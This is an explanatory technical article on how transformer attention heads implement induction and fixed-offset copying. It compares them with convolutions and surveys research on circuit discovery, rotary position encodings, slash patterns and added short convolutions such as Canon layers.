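A one-layer model can imitate induction in special cases. Elhage and colleagues describe its heads as learning "skip-trigrams", patterns of three tokens in which the first may be far back. For example, the name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole name and predict "alph". This works because the model learned during training which tokens go together, whereas an induction head can complete a pair without the model having learned that pair.

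Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved how large the gap is. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. For a single attention layer with $h$ heads, vectors of $m$ numbers and $p$ bits of precision, a sequence of length $n$ requires

$$h\,m\,p\ \geq\ c\,n$$

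for some constant $c$. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector size can stay constant while $p$ grows only as $\log n$.

The proof uses sequences of the form $e_1,f_1,e_2,f_2,\dots,e_k,f_k,?$. Each $f$ is an arbitrary bit. One of the $e$'s is a question mark and the rest are zero, so the correct final output is the bit right after that earlier question mark. Suppose Alice knows the bits and Bob knows where the question mark is. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average whose numerator and denominator each split into a part from the $f$'s and a part from the $e$'s. In a single layer, the $f$ part does not depend on where the question mark is, so Alice can compute it and send it to Bob, who adds the $e$ part and obtains the answer. Her message takes on the order of $mp$ bits per head. The question mark could precede any of the $k$ bits, so the message must contain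 at least $k$ bits in total, which gives the bound. A two-layer model avoids this problem because its first layer can store $e_i$ at the position of $f_i$ before the last position attends to it in the second layer.

The theorem applies to models that are right on every possible sequence. It does not rule out a one-layer model that does well on ordinary text, where many continuations are predictable from the tokens alone.

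### A rule without a fixed span

The previous-token head reads from a fixed relative position, as one offset of a convolution kernel does. No kernel can do the second step, because the distance to the right token varies between sentences. In the Dursley example, the induction head reads five positions back. A convolution with a large weight at offset $-5$ would find the right token in this sentence but the wrong one in most others.

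Induction heads are commonly tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) used 50,000 sequences, each consisting of 500 random tokens, a separator and the same 500 tokens again. At each step through the second copy, a perfect induction head reads the token 500 positions back. Its attention pattern there is a shift matrix, like $S_\Delta$ in a convolution. But if the repeated block had 50 tokens, the same weights would produce a shift of 50, because the weights contain the rule "read the token whose predecessor matches the current token" and the distance comes from the input.

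The span can therefore be five tokens or five thousand, up to the length of the context. Distance still has an indirect effect, because the softmax divides attention among more tokens in a longer text. Suppose a match scores 6 and every other position scores 0. With eight positions, the match gets $e^6/(e^6+7)$, or about 98% of the attention. With 5,000 positions, it gets only about 7%, and would need a score of about 12.6 to get 98%. The required score grows with the logarithm of the length, so a head can remain selective over long texts if its matching matrix is strong enough.

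Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, wrote the rule as a formula. For a text of $L$ tokens, the prediction is a weighted average of earlier tokens,

$$\text{IH}(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\sum_{s=2}^{L-1}\pi_s\,x_s,\qquad \pi_s=\frac{e^{\,x_L^\top W x_{s-1}}}{\sum_{\nu=2}^{L-1}e^{\,x_L^\top W x_{\nu-1}}}$$

They proved that two layers with one head each can approximate this function, with an error bound that does not depend on text length. In their construction, the first layer uses only relative position to store the pair $(x_{s-1},x_s)$ at each position $s$, and the second layer uses only content.

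Because the formula takes an average, the head splits its attention among earlier occurrences of a token. If "D" has led to "urs" twice and to "obbs" once, the head copies a mixture with twice as much "urs" as "obbs". A circuit can reduce this mixing by matching more of the preceding text, so that a match on "Mr D" gets more attention than a match on "D" alone. Wang and colleagues show that two layers are enough for this too, but the first layer needs more heads as the matching phrase gets longer. Together, those heads collect a fixed window of recent tokens, much as a small convolutional kernel would.

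This also changes how researchers can draw the weights. In InceptionV1, the weights between two neurons form a picture with one cell per offset. Elhage and colleagues point out that the corresponding weights in a transformer are indexed by attention head instead. One cell would represent "the previous token" and another "the token after the last occurrence of this one". Researchers can read such a list only after working out what each head attends to, and it loses the spatial arrangement that made the curve detectors easy to recognise.

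### A position can describe other tokens

After the first layer, the vector at position 3 encodes both the token "urs" and the fact that "D" came before it. Elhage and colleagues prefer the name "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly because the vector at a position often contains information about tokens other than the one there.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), an informal set of notes, restates the induction circuit in terms of features. If X is a feature that detects some property of a token, prev(X) is a feature for "the previous token had X", and say(X) is a feature that makes the model output something with X. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). The induction head's QK circuit matches X at the current position with prev(X) at an earlier one, and its OV circuit turns the X at that earlier position into say(X). If the current token follows Y, the head also favours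 keys that have Y two tokens back. The notes explain that the eigenvalue tests worked because token embeddings serve as simple X features and the output matrix supplies the say(X) features. *Circuits Updates* describes what Anthropic expects such heads to look like and presents no new measurements of them.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did measure these interactions in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the vectors at both positions as sums of sparse-autoencoder features, as in the work on InceptionV1. In the same notation, the attention score becomes

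$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\,f_b(x_j)\;d_a^\top W_{QK}\,d_b$$

plus terms for the bias and for whatever the features miss. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made a head attend where it did.

One of their prompts mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the first step, much as expected, several heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for "last token was Aunt" becomes active. But the strongest interactions behind this step pair features for first names with features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr". So in this prompt, content helps determine a step that a simple model performs by position alone.

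At the second "Aunt", the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where they entered the QK circuits of the chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The intervention had to cover roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. The induction circuit in a large model is thus spread over many heads, and several kinds of match contribute to it. When the aunt is "Mary Sue", for instance, "Mary" matches "token after Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features match one another independently. The method explains individual attention scores but does not automatically show which competing positions mattered in the softmax. The study also did not address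 the role of position, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

Matches need not involve the same word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in the same model that matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit pairs an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break. The paper also reports heads that match words across languages or match "aunt" with "uncle". Heads in early layers often copy literally, while looser matching is more typical of the middle layers.

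In the same study, one position carries information about a different token. A text about a trip to Zambia mentions Ivory Coast once. At "Ivory", one head puts 87% of its attention on the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, because an earlier head had read the name of a Zambian nonprofit elsewhere in the text and written Zambian features at "a". The later head seems to link places that do not belong together, and it partly responds to those features. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 8%. Substituting other African countries gave a median of 27%, so a mismatch of countries explains only some of the original strength.

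A location in a convolutional network also contains information about its surroundings, but only within its receptive field, whereas the Zambian features could have come from any earlier token. Someone who labels features by the tokens where they are active could easily conclude that a Zambian feature is related to the word "a".

### Should a circuit include positions?

The Dursley trace specifies three positions and what happens at each. Most automatic methods for finding circuits don't distinguish between positions. They treat the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and search for the connections, or edges, that matter for a task. Each edge is included in the circuit either at every position or at none.

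Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, argue that this loses important parts of a mechanism. They start from edge attribution patching, which estimates how much a task score $M$ would change if an edge from $u$ to $v$ carried its value from an altered input:

$$g(u\to v)\approx(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and altered inputs, and $\nabla_v M$ is the sensitivity of the score to the input of $v$. Adding these estimates over positions can misrank edges in two ways. An edge with estimates of $+10$ at one position and $-9$ at another totals 1 and looks unimportant. An edge with 2 at each of ten positions totals 20 and outranks one with 15 at the single position where the task is decided.

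To see how often this matters, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The model should name Mary. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of sentences. For the overestimation of weak but widespread edges, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

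The formula above also applies only when $u$ and $v$ are at the same position, so it leaves out the steps in which attention moves information. The new method, position-aware edge attribution patching, includes these steps. For a head at position $t$, it replaces either the query vector at $t$ or one key or value vector at an earlier position. It then recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the task score's sensitivity to that output. In the Dursley example, the key from position 3 would capture the match with "D", and the value from position 3 would capture the copying of "urs".

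Scores for separate positions are hard to average over texts of different lengths. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a dataset schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every example. The subject span, for instance, contains "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "Black Plague", which has more tokens, in another example. For each pair of spans, they add up the scores of all edges between them and average the result over the dataset. To test a circuit on a sentence, they expand every span back into its tokens.

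Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, can write and apply the schema. It does better when it is also told which tokens most affect the model under study. Without that information, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span. When it had the information, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-designed schema did, and circuits became more faithful at small sizes.

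The tests covered three tasks on GPT-2 small and the larger Llama-3-8B, using 500 examples to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. The main measure was how often the circuit alone gave the same next token as the full model. Circuits that distinguish positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that don't. On the task with years, a preliminary comparison found similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit without positions must include an edge at every position even if the task uses it at only one. But leaving out this unused computation is also the practical reason to use the method.

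Positions in the induction circuit should be labelled by role, such as "earlier occurrence", "token after it" and "current token", rather than by number, because the match may be five tokens back in one text and 500 in the next. A schema can express these roles only if they come in the same order in every example, and someone still has to choose the labels. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that there is no agreed standard for a good schema.

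Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, mainly study a task close to induction. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to output D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models, using either rare or common tokens. The circuits contained different edges, but those found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones too. The edges shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. A difference in edges is therefore weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms.

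These circuits did not specify positions, so two of them could have used the same edges at different positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore computed a separate attribution score for each edge at each position and compared the scores for different frequency bands by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. Keeping the positions separate hardly changed the similarity between bands, which was 0.949–0.982 across the five models, compared with 0.948–0.987 when they summed the scores over positions. They did find a small but statistically clear difference in where the bands used the shared edges.

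They warn against reading too much into either result. They did not test whether a circuit restricted to particular positions transfers between bands, so the small difference is no evidence that the bands use different computations. Positive and negative scores can cancel in the sum, so comparing the two ranges cannot separate the effect of which edges a circuit uses from the effect of where it uses them. The check also scored edges but did not search for new, position-specific circuits.

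Another limitation is that the altered prompts changed only the five tokens of the repeated prefix, so all 17 earlier positions received a score of exactly zero. In an induction circuit, those positions include the ones where the previous-token head acts. The high similarity therefore describes how the models use the repeated phrase, and the scores could not capture the half of the circuit that involves the previous-token head.

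## Attention heads that read a fixed offset

A fixed-offset head reads the token a constant number of steps back, regardless of the text. The simplest kind is the previous-token head, which reads one step back in almost any sentence. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads but locate their own sources by content. A perfect fixed-offset head with offset $r$ has the attention pattern $S_{-r}$, the same shift matrix that a convolution uses for one offset of its kernel, which makes fixed-offset heads the closest thing to a kernel that transformers learn.

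### Positional heads in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found such heads in models that translate English into Russian, German or French. They studied the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence, which had six layers of eight heads. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the token just before or just after the current one. (An encoder has no causal mask, so its heads can read forward.)

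In every one of these heads, the largest attention weight averaged more than 0.8, although the definition does not require attention to be so concentrated. Most of them were also among the heads that contributed most to the translation, according to a method that traces a prediction back through the network and divides the credit among its parts.

To test the heads' importance more directly, Voita and colleagues put a gate on every head and trained the model further with a penalty for each open gate. On film subtitles, removing 44 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.25 points from about 32. When 17 heads remained, they still included positional heads, heads that followed grammatical relations, and one that attended to rare words. With fewer heads, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations.

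Position and grammar are hard to separate in English, where an adjective usually comes right before its noun. In one dataset, always choosing the most common relative position found a noun's adjective 72% of the time, and the best head found it 74% of the time. For verbs and their objects, the same method was right 41% of the time and the best head was right 78% of the time, so that head must have used more than distance.

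### A convolution made of heads

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer can reproduce any convolution if it has one head for every offset in the kernel and the heads are large enough. Suppose that head $h$ attends only to the position $\Delta_h$ away from the current one. The formula for attention then loses its inner sum:

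$$y_i=\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}\,x_j=\sum_h W^h_{OV}\,x_{i+\Delta_h}$$

The right-hand side is a convolution, with $W^h_{OV}$ in place of $W_{\Delta_h}$. Each head supplies the shift matrix for one offset, and its value and output matrices supply the kernel's weights for that offset.

It remains to show that a head can have such a pattern. Cordonnier and colleagues remove the content from the score and let it depend only on how far the relative position $\delta=j-i$ is from the chosen offset:

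$$s_{ij}=-\alpha\,\|\delta-\Delta_h\|^2=-\alpha\left(\|\delta\|^2-2\,\Delta_h\cdot\delta\right)-\alpha\|\Delta_h\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a dot product between a vector specific to the head, $-\alpha(1,-2\Delta_{h,1},-2\Delta_{h,2})$, and one that encodes the relative position, $(\|\delta\|^2,\delta_1,\delta_2)$. Three numbers per relative position are therefore enough for an image, and two for a line of text. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the attention more sharply on the chosen position, which on a line of text receives 98.7% of it at $\alpha=5$ and 99.99% at $\alpha=10$.

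A $K\times K$ kernel takes $K^2$ heads, and a kernel of width $K$ on text takes $K$. The theorem also limits the convolution's output channels to the dimension of a head, because a head's rank is limited, as described earlier. With 768 numbers per position and heads of size 64, twelve heads with the same offset could together form a full-rank matrix $W_\Delta$, but a kernel of width three would then need 36 heads, three times as many as such a layer usually has.

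For a small case, take the kernel from the worked example earlier, with weights of 3 for the left neighbour, 1 for the position itself and 2 for the right neighbour, and apply it to $x=(1,0,2)$. Three heads with offsets $-1$, $0$ and $+1$ read the shifted copies of the input, and their output weights scale them:

$$3\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\7\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

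This is the convolution's output, but it relies on the zeros at the ends. Each row of an attention pattern sums to one, so the first head must read some position even when it has no left neighbour. With the score above and a large $\alpha$, it reads the nearest available position, which is the current one, and the output becomes $(4,7,6)$. Cordonnier and colleagues avoid this by adding zeros around the input.

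The heads do not each have to attend to a single offset. Suppose one head splits its attention 80 to 20 between the left neighbour and the current position, and another does the reverse. With output weights of $11/3$ and $1/3$, they give the left neighbour a total weight of $0.8\cdot\tfrac{11}{3}+0.2\cdot\tfrac13=3$ and the current position a weight of 1. In general, weighted sums of the attention patterns only need to produce the required shifts, so a layer could compute a convolution even if none of its heads matches a single offset of the kernel.

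However, blurring does not reduce the number of heads needed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* by comparing ranks. The weights of a kernel with one output channel form a table with a row for each of the $K^2$ offsets and a column for each input channel. Each head contributes a table of rank one, because every entry is the attention weight for an offset multiplied by the value weight for a channel. Fewer than $K^2$ heads therefore add up to a table of rank below $K^2$, and some kernels have tables of rank $K^2$. A 5×5 kernel on pixels therefore needs 25 heads. In a vision transformer, each token is a patch of the image and already contains many neighbouring pixels, so nine sufficiently large heads are enough for any kernel less than twice as wide as the patch.

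The theorem shows what attention can compute, which may differ from what it learns. Cordonnier and colleagues therefore trained a network of six attention layers with nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The heads used the quadratic score, with offsets that started at random and changed during training. The offsets came to form a grid around the current pixel, close to it in the first two layers and more widely spaced in later ones. The network classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, the same as an 18-layer ResNet, but used more than five times as much computation.

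In a second version, the network learned its own encoding of relative position. Some heads in the early layers still focused on single pixels at a fixed shift, while others spread their attention over symmetric or distant patterns. When the attention scores could also depend on content, a few heads in the second and third layers still used a fixed shift, and others attended according to the image content. Training on images therefore produces some kernel-like heads, mixed with other kinds. Cordonnier and colleagues did not test text, and they say they have shown only that attention can perform convolution on sequences.

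Other researchers used the construction as a starting point for training. *ConViT* (2021) describes a vision transformer whose position-based attention layers can start as convolutions, and *Transformed CNNs* (2021) converts the convolutional layers of a trained network into attention layers. Li and colleagues trained a network with convolutions, then moved the weights into attention heads, which helped considerably when training data were scarce.

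### Why one head needs a position signal

The quadratic score above depends on an encoding of relative position. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that a single head without any positional encoding cannot be a previous-token head. Their definition requires that, for any error $\epsilon$ and any maximum length, some setting of the head's weights gives the preceding token more than $1-\epsilon$ of the attention at every position.

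Their counterexample has three tokens: a start marker followed by the same word twice, as in "the the". In a first-layer NoPE head, a key depends only on the token, so the two copies have equal keys. At position 3, the head should read position 2 and ignore position 3, but the scores $s_{32}$ and $s_{33}$ are equal. The weight on position 2 is therefore

$$A_{32}=\frac{e^{s_{32}}}{e^{s_{31}}+2e^{s_{32}}}=\frac{1}{e^{s_{31}-s_{32}}+2}<\frac12$$

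No choice of weights raises the limit, and with ten copies in a row it would be a tenth. The same example rules out a "diagonal" head, which attends only to the current position. A NoPE head can still learn that "New" often precedes "York" and attend from "York" to "New", but this relies on knowledge about words and fails when "New" also occurs elsewhere in the text.

Barbero and colleagues limit the result to a head "operating in isolation". In a deeper layer, the vectors for the two copies may differ, because the causal mask has let earlier heads read different amounts of text at the two positions. The proof therefore does not rule out that a whole NoPE model can attend to the previous token. It does apply to the first layer, where Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google that uses RoPE, has one of its previous-token heads.

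With RoPE, a head can do it by using the same query $\psi$ at every position and the same key $R_r\psi$, which is the query rotated forward by $r$ steps. RoPE then rotates the query by a further $i$ steps and the key by a further $j$. The total rotations agree when $j+r=i$, so the key exactly $r$ steps back lines up with the query. If $\psi_l$ is the $l$-th pair of coordinates and $\theta_l$ the angle it turns per token, the score before the usual scaling is

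$$s_{ij}=\psi\cdot(R_{j-i+r}\,\psi)=\sum_l\|\psi_l\|^2\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j-r)\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the chosen offset $r$. At any other offset their sum is smaller, and making $\psi$ longer increases the gap until nearly all the attention goes to the token at offset $r$. Setting $r=1$ gives a previous-token head, and $r=0$ gives a diagonal one. The same argument works for any other offset.

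Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B had learned something very similar. The pairs rotate at speeds from one radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of a radian, and most of the model's heads rely on the slow ones. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads made unusual use of the fastest pairs. One was diagonal, meaning that each token attended to itself, and the other attended to the previous token. Fast pairs suit this purpose because a shift of one token misaligns them, whereas the slowest pair takes about 10,000 tokens to turn one radian. It's unclear what the diagonal heads are for. They correspond to the centre weight of a kernel, but the residual stream already carries each vector forward, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that such heads may just be a flaw of training.

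### Cosines that agree at one offset

In principle a single rotating pair is enough. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) gives an error bound for a head that uses only the fastest pair, so that its score is $\beta\cos(i-j-r)$. In a context of at most $N$ tokens, the share of attention that goes to wrong positions is no more than

$$N\,e^{-\beta m_N},\qquad m_N=\min_{1\le u\le N}(1-\cos u)$$

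The bound goes to zero as $\beta$ grows, but $\beta$ may have to be very large. The token 44 steps beyond the target has nearly the same score as the target, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns ($1-\cos 44\approx0.00016$). Limiting that token to 1% of the attention would require a $\beta$ of about 29,000. In the diagonal head that Barbero and colleagues examined in detail, no pair had a norm above 10, so one pair could add at most 100 to the unscaled score.

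Using several pairs is much more efficient. For example, three pairs could turn by 1, 0.7 and 0.4 radians per token (round numbers chosen for illustration) and all align at an offset of 2. The table compares the fastest pair's cosine alone with the sum of all three cosines.

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\cos(n-2)$ | −0.42 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
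| Sum of three cosines | 0.45 | 2.23 | 3.00 | 2.23 | 0.45 | −1.13 | −1.63 | −1.07 | −0.27 |

The fastest cosine has nearly completed a turn eight steps back, so it is almost as high there as at the target. The other two are negative there and cancel it. If each of the three cosines has an amplitude of 5, the softmax over these nine positions gives the target 96% of the attention and each of its neighbours 2%. The fastest cosine alone, with an amplitude of 15, reaches the same maximum score but gives the target only 64%, and most of the rest goes to the token eight steps back.

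Models also learn such solutions in training. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes a task that requires a head to read the token at a fixed offset. With RoPE, the learned attention peaked exactly at the required offset for every offset tested from 2 to 5. ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, worked for an offset of 1 but reached only 11–13% accuracy for an offset of 2, compared with 5% for guessing. It kept attending to the token one step back, as expected from a penalty that always favours the nearer token. In the same experiments, dividing a fixed width among more heads left each head with fewer rotating pairs and a broader peak. On sequences of 48 tokens, the highest attention weight fell from 0.69 with one head to 0.30 with four.

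### Slash patterns in larger models

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for fixed-offset heads in three open language models: Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a picture of the attention pattern, a fixed offset appears as a line parallel to the main diagonal, hence "slash". They call a head slash-dominant at offset $r$ if its average weight along that line,

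$$\frac{1}{N-r}\sum_{i=r+1}^{N}A_{i,\,i-r},$$

is at least $\kappa$ when averaged over many prompts. They used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens, left out attention involving the first four positions, and set $\kappa=0.1$. This is a looser standard than the one for the translation models, since a head can qualify with 90% of its attention elsewhere.

All three models had slash-dominant heads with offsets below 5, including heads in Qwen2.5-7B at offsets of 0, 1 and 2. To test whether the text mattered, Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens. The slash lines remained, and the average weights were generally at least as high as before. Some heads weakened, but most kept more than half of their original weight.

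These heads read a fixed offset because their queries and keys hardly vary from token to token. In each model's slash-dominant heads, on average, more than 90% of the total squared length of either the queries or the keys lay along a single direction. The share was lower in the other heads. The vectors entering the heads did vary, and the weight matrices were not restricted to one direction. Cheng and colleagues trace the effect in the first layers of Gemma and Llama to the token embeddings, which all lie at a similar angle to a common axis that the query or key matrix amplifies. In Qwen2.5, they attribute it to the size of a learned constant included in the queries and keys.

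When the queries and keys are nearly constant, only RoPE can make one score differ from another:

$$s_{ij}\approx\sum_l A_l\cos\big(\theta_l(i-j)+\varphi_l\big)$$

Here $A_l$ is the amplitude of the $l$-th pair and $\varphi_l$ is the initial angle between its query and key. The construction by Barbero and colleagues is the special case $\varphi_l=-r\theta_l$, which makes all the cosines peak at the same offset. The alignment in a trained head can be less exact, as long as the sum is highest at one offset.

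Cheng and colleagues also tested which rotations matter by dividing the 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow bands and stopping the rotation of six pairs in one band at a time. Stopping fast pairs reduced the weight on the line the most, and stopping slow pairs had the least effect. This agrees with the findings on Gemma, but most of each band kept rotating, so the test does not show what a head would do without the whole band. They also proved that, in a two-layer model much simpler than the ones they measured, gradient descent produces a previous-token head when the embeddings share a direction and the cosines add up to a single sharp peak.

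The same study reports lines at much longer distances in Qwen2.5-7B, at offsets of 804, 937 and 1,934. These are far weaker, with average weights on the order of 0.001. A head that spread its attention evenly over 6,000 tokens would average about 0.0004 at an offset of 937. The long-distance lines also appear with random tokens, so they are a real property of the heads. But a head that puts a thousandth of its attention on one offset has little in common with a kernel.

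They may even be a side effect of rotation. In the example with three cosines, all three pairs come close to a whole number of turns after 63 tokens. The score 65 steps back is therefore 2.98, compared with 3.00 at the intended offset, so in a longer text that token gets nearly as much attention as the target. In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such repeats "ghost" sub-diagonals and prove that if all the queries are identical and all the keys are identical, the highest score recurs, to within any tolerance, at infinitely many distances. In a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, a considerable share of the attention went to these sub-diagonals.

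Du and colleagues fix this by counting each pair's contribution only up to the distance at which the pair completes its first turn. This removed the ghost lines from that head and, without retraining, raised the average score on a long-context benchmark from 35.7 to 40.0. Three of the four other models they tested also improved, but Llama3.1-8B got worse. They also trained small models on a sequence in which each number is the sum of the preceding four, modulo 1,000, a task that calls for a short fixed window. When the sequences were twice as long as those in training, heads in the modified model kept 82.8% of their attention on nearby tokens, compared with 76.7% in the standard model. At least some of the long-distance lines therefore seem to be distractions, although this experiment did not examine the heads in Qwen2.5-7B.

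### Where a head differs from a kernel

The theorem gives each offset of a kernel its own head, but in trained models attention to one offset can be spread across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a small language model in which one head puts most of its attention on the previous token and several others put a substantial amount there. Splitting the layer's weights into simpler components revealed one query component and one key component that together produce this behaviour across heads, so studying only the strongest previous-token head would miss part of the mechanism. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

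Softmax weights are also never negative, so a single head can only average its neighbours, and no output matrix can recover their difference from that average. A convolutional kernel can detect an edge by subtracting one neighbour from the other, with weights such as $(-1,0,1)$. Two heads can do the same if each reads one neighbour and their output matrices have opposite signs. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, would need at least two heads for each input feature.

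The causal mask prevents the heads in a language model from reading later tokens, and the explicit convolutions that some language models include have the same restriction. An image kernel, by contrast, usually extends equally far on all sides, and the translation encoders had heads for the next token as well as the previous one.

The largest difference is that a head's offset can depend on the text. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the start of the text. The head uses fast pairs, apparently to check one step back, and a band of slow pairs that seems to direct it to the start marker. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, a single head learned to switch between offsets of 1 and 3 depending on a special token at the reading position, with perfect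 accuracy on sequences like those in training. A kernel would have to read both offsets every time, and a later layer would have to discard one.

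## Short convolutions added to language models

Transformers use whole attention heads to copy from a token one or two steps back, which a convolution can do with a few weights. Some researchers have therefore added small convolutions to language models. If copying from nearby tokens takes up attention capacity that could be used for other things, these models should learn faster or need fewer layers.

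### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in their 2022 work on induction heads, to test whether induction causes the sudden improvement in how models use earlier text. Ordinary one-layer models show neither the improvement nor induction heads, because their keys lack information about the preceding token.

Olsson and colleagues supplied the missing information by "smearing" the keys. In each head, one trainable number $\alpha$ determines how much of the previous key to mix into the current one:

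$$\tilde k_j=\sigma\,k_j+(1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}$$

This is a convolution of width two that acts only on the keys. In the text "Mr Dursley smiled. Mr D", the score between the last token and "urs" at position 3 becomes

$$q_8\cdot\tilde k_3=\sigma\,q_8\cdot k_3+(1-\sigma)\,q_8\cdot k_2$$

The key $k_2$ belongs to the first "D". If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the head can find "urs" by matching "D" with "D". The value still comes from "urs" alone, so the head copies the right token, and the computation fits in one layer. Sanford and colleagues' lower bound for one-layer models no longer applies, because their proof requires keys that don't depend on the preceding token.

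Olsson and colleagues measured how much models use earlier text by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with that at the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, the error is lower at the later token, and early in training this gap jumps from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. With smeared keys, a one-layer model also showed this kind of jump, and a two-layer model showed it earlier than the same model without them. A single shift by one token was therefore enough to replace the previous-token head in induction. They tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers and considered the evidence weak for large models.

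### Canon layers

Other designers added short convolutions simply to improve performance. Primer, a transformer variant from 2021, applies one to the queries, keys and values, and Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has one built in. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied the convolution as a component in its own right and called it a Canon layer, after the musical form in which a melody returns at fixed delays. The layer computes

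$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{r=0}^{3}w_r\odot h_{t-r}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, each $w_r$ is a vector of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Vectors at positions before the start of the text are set to zero. The separate $h_t$ is a residual link, which adds the original vector to the convolution's output.

In the notation used earlier for convolutions, a Canon layer's matrix $W_\Delta$ is diagonal for each offset, so the layer moves information between tokens but does not mix channels. With 768 channels and a width of four, it has 3,072 weights, whereas a full kernel would have about 2.4 million. Its weights can be negative, so it can subtract one token's value from the next token's, which a single attention head cannot do.

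A Canon layer can go in four places in each transformer layer. Canon-A comes before attention, and Canon-B acts on the queries, keys and values, so smeared keys are a narrow version of it. Canon-C comes before the MLP, and Canon-D sits inside the MLP, just before the nonlinear function. A single Canon layer reaches back three tokens. Because C and D act one after the other, together they can carry information six tokens further in every transformer layer, or 72 tokens in a 12-layer model, without attention.

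Even Canon layers with fixed random weights clearly improved a transformer on Allen-Zhu's tests. However, giving all channels the same weights, such as 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three preceding tokens, can make a model worse. Shared weights shrink each neighbour's vector without changing its direction, so later layers cannot easily distinguish which offset it came from. Random weights change the direction differently at each offset. For a vector of 768 entries of similar size, the copies at two different offsets typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Later layers can learn to read these nearly independent directions, so the fixed random filter is useful for marking where information came from and does not need to detect any particular pattern.

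### Tests on synthetic tasks

Allen-Zhu first tested the Canon layers on small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. In a copying task with 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer with RoPE needed vectors of at least 128 numbers. A two-layer transformer, or a one-layer transformer with Canon, copied perfectly with vectors of 16 numbers. As in the smeared-key result, the convolution took the place of an attention layer.

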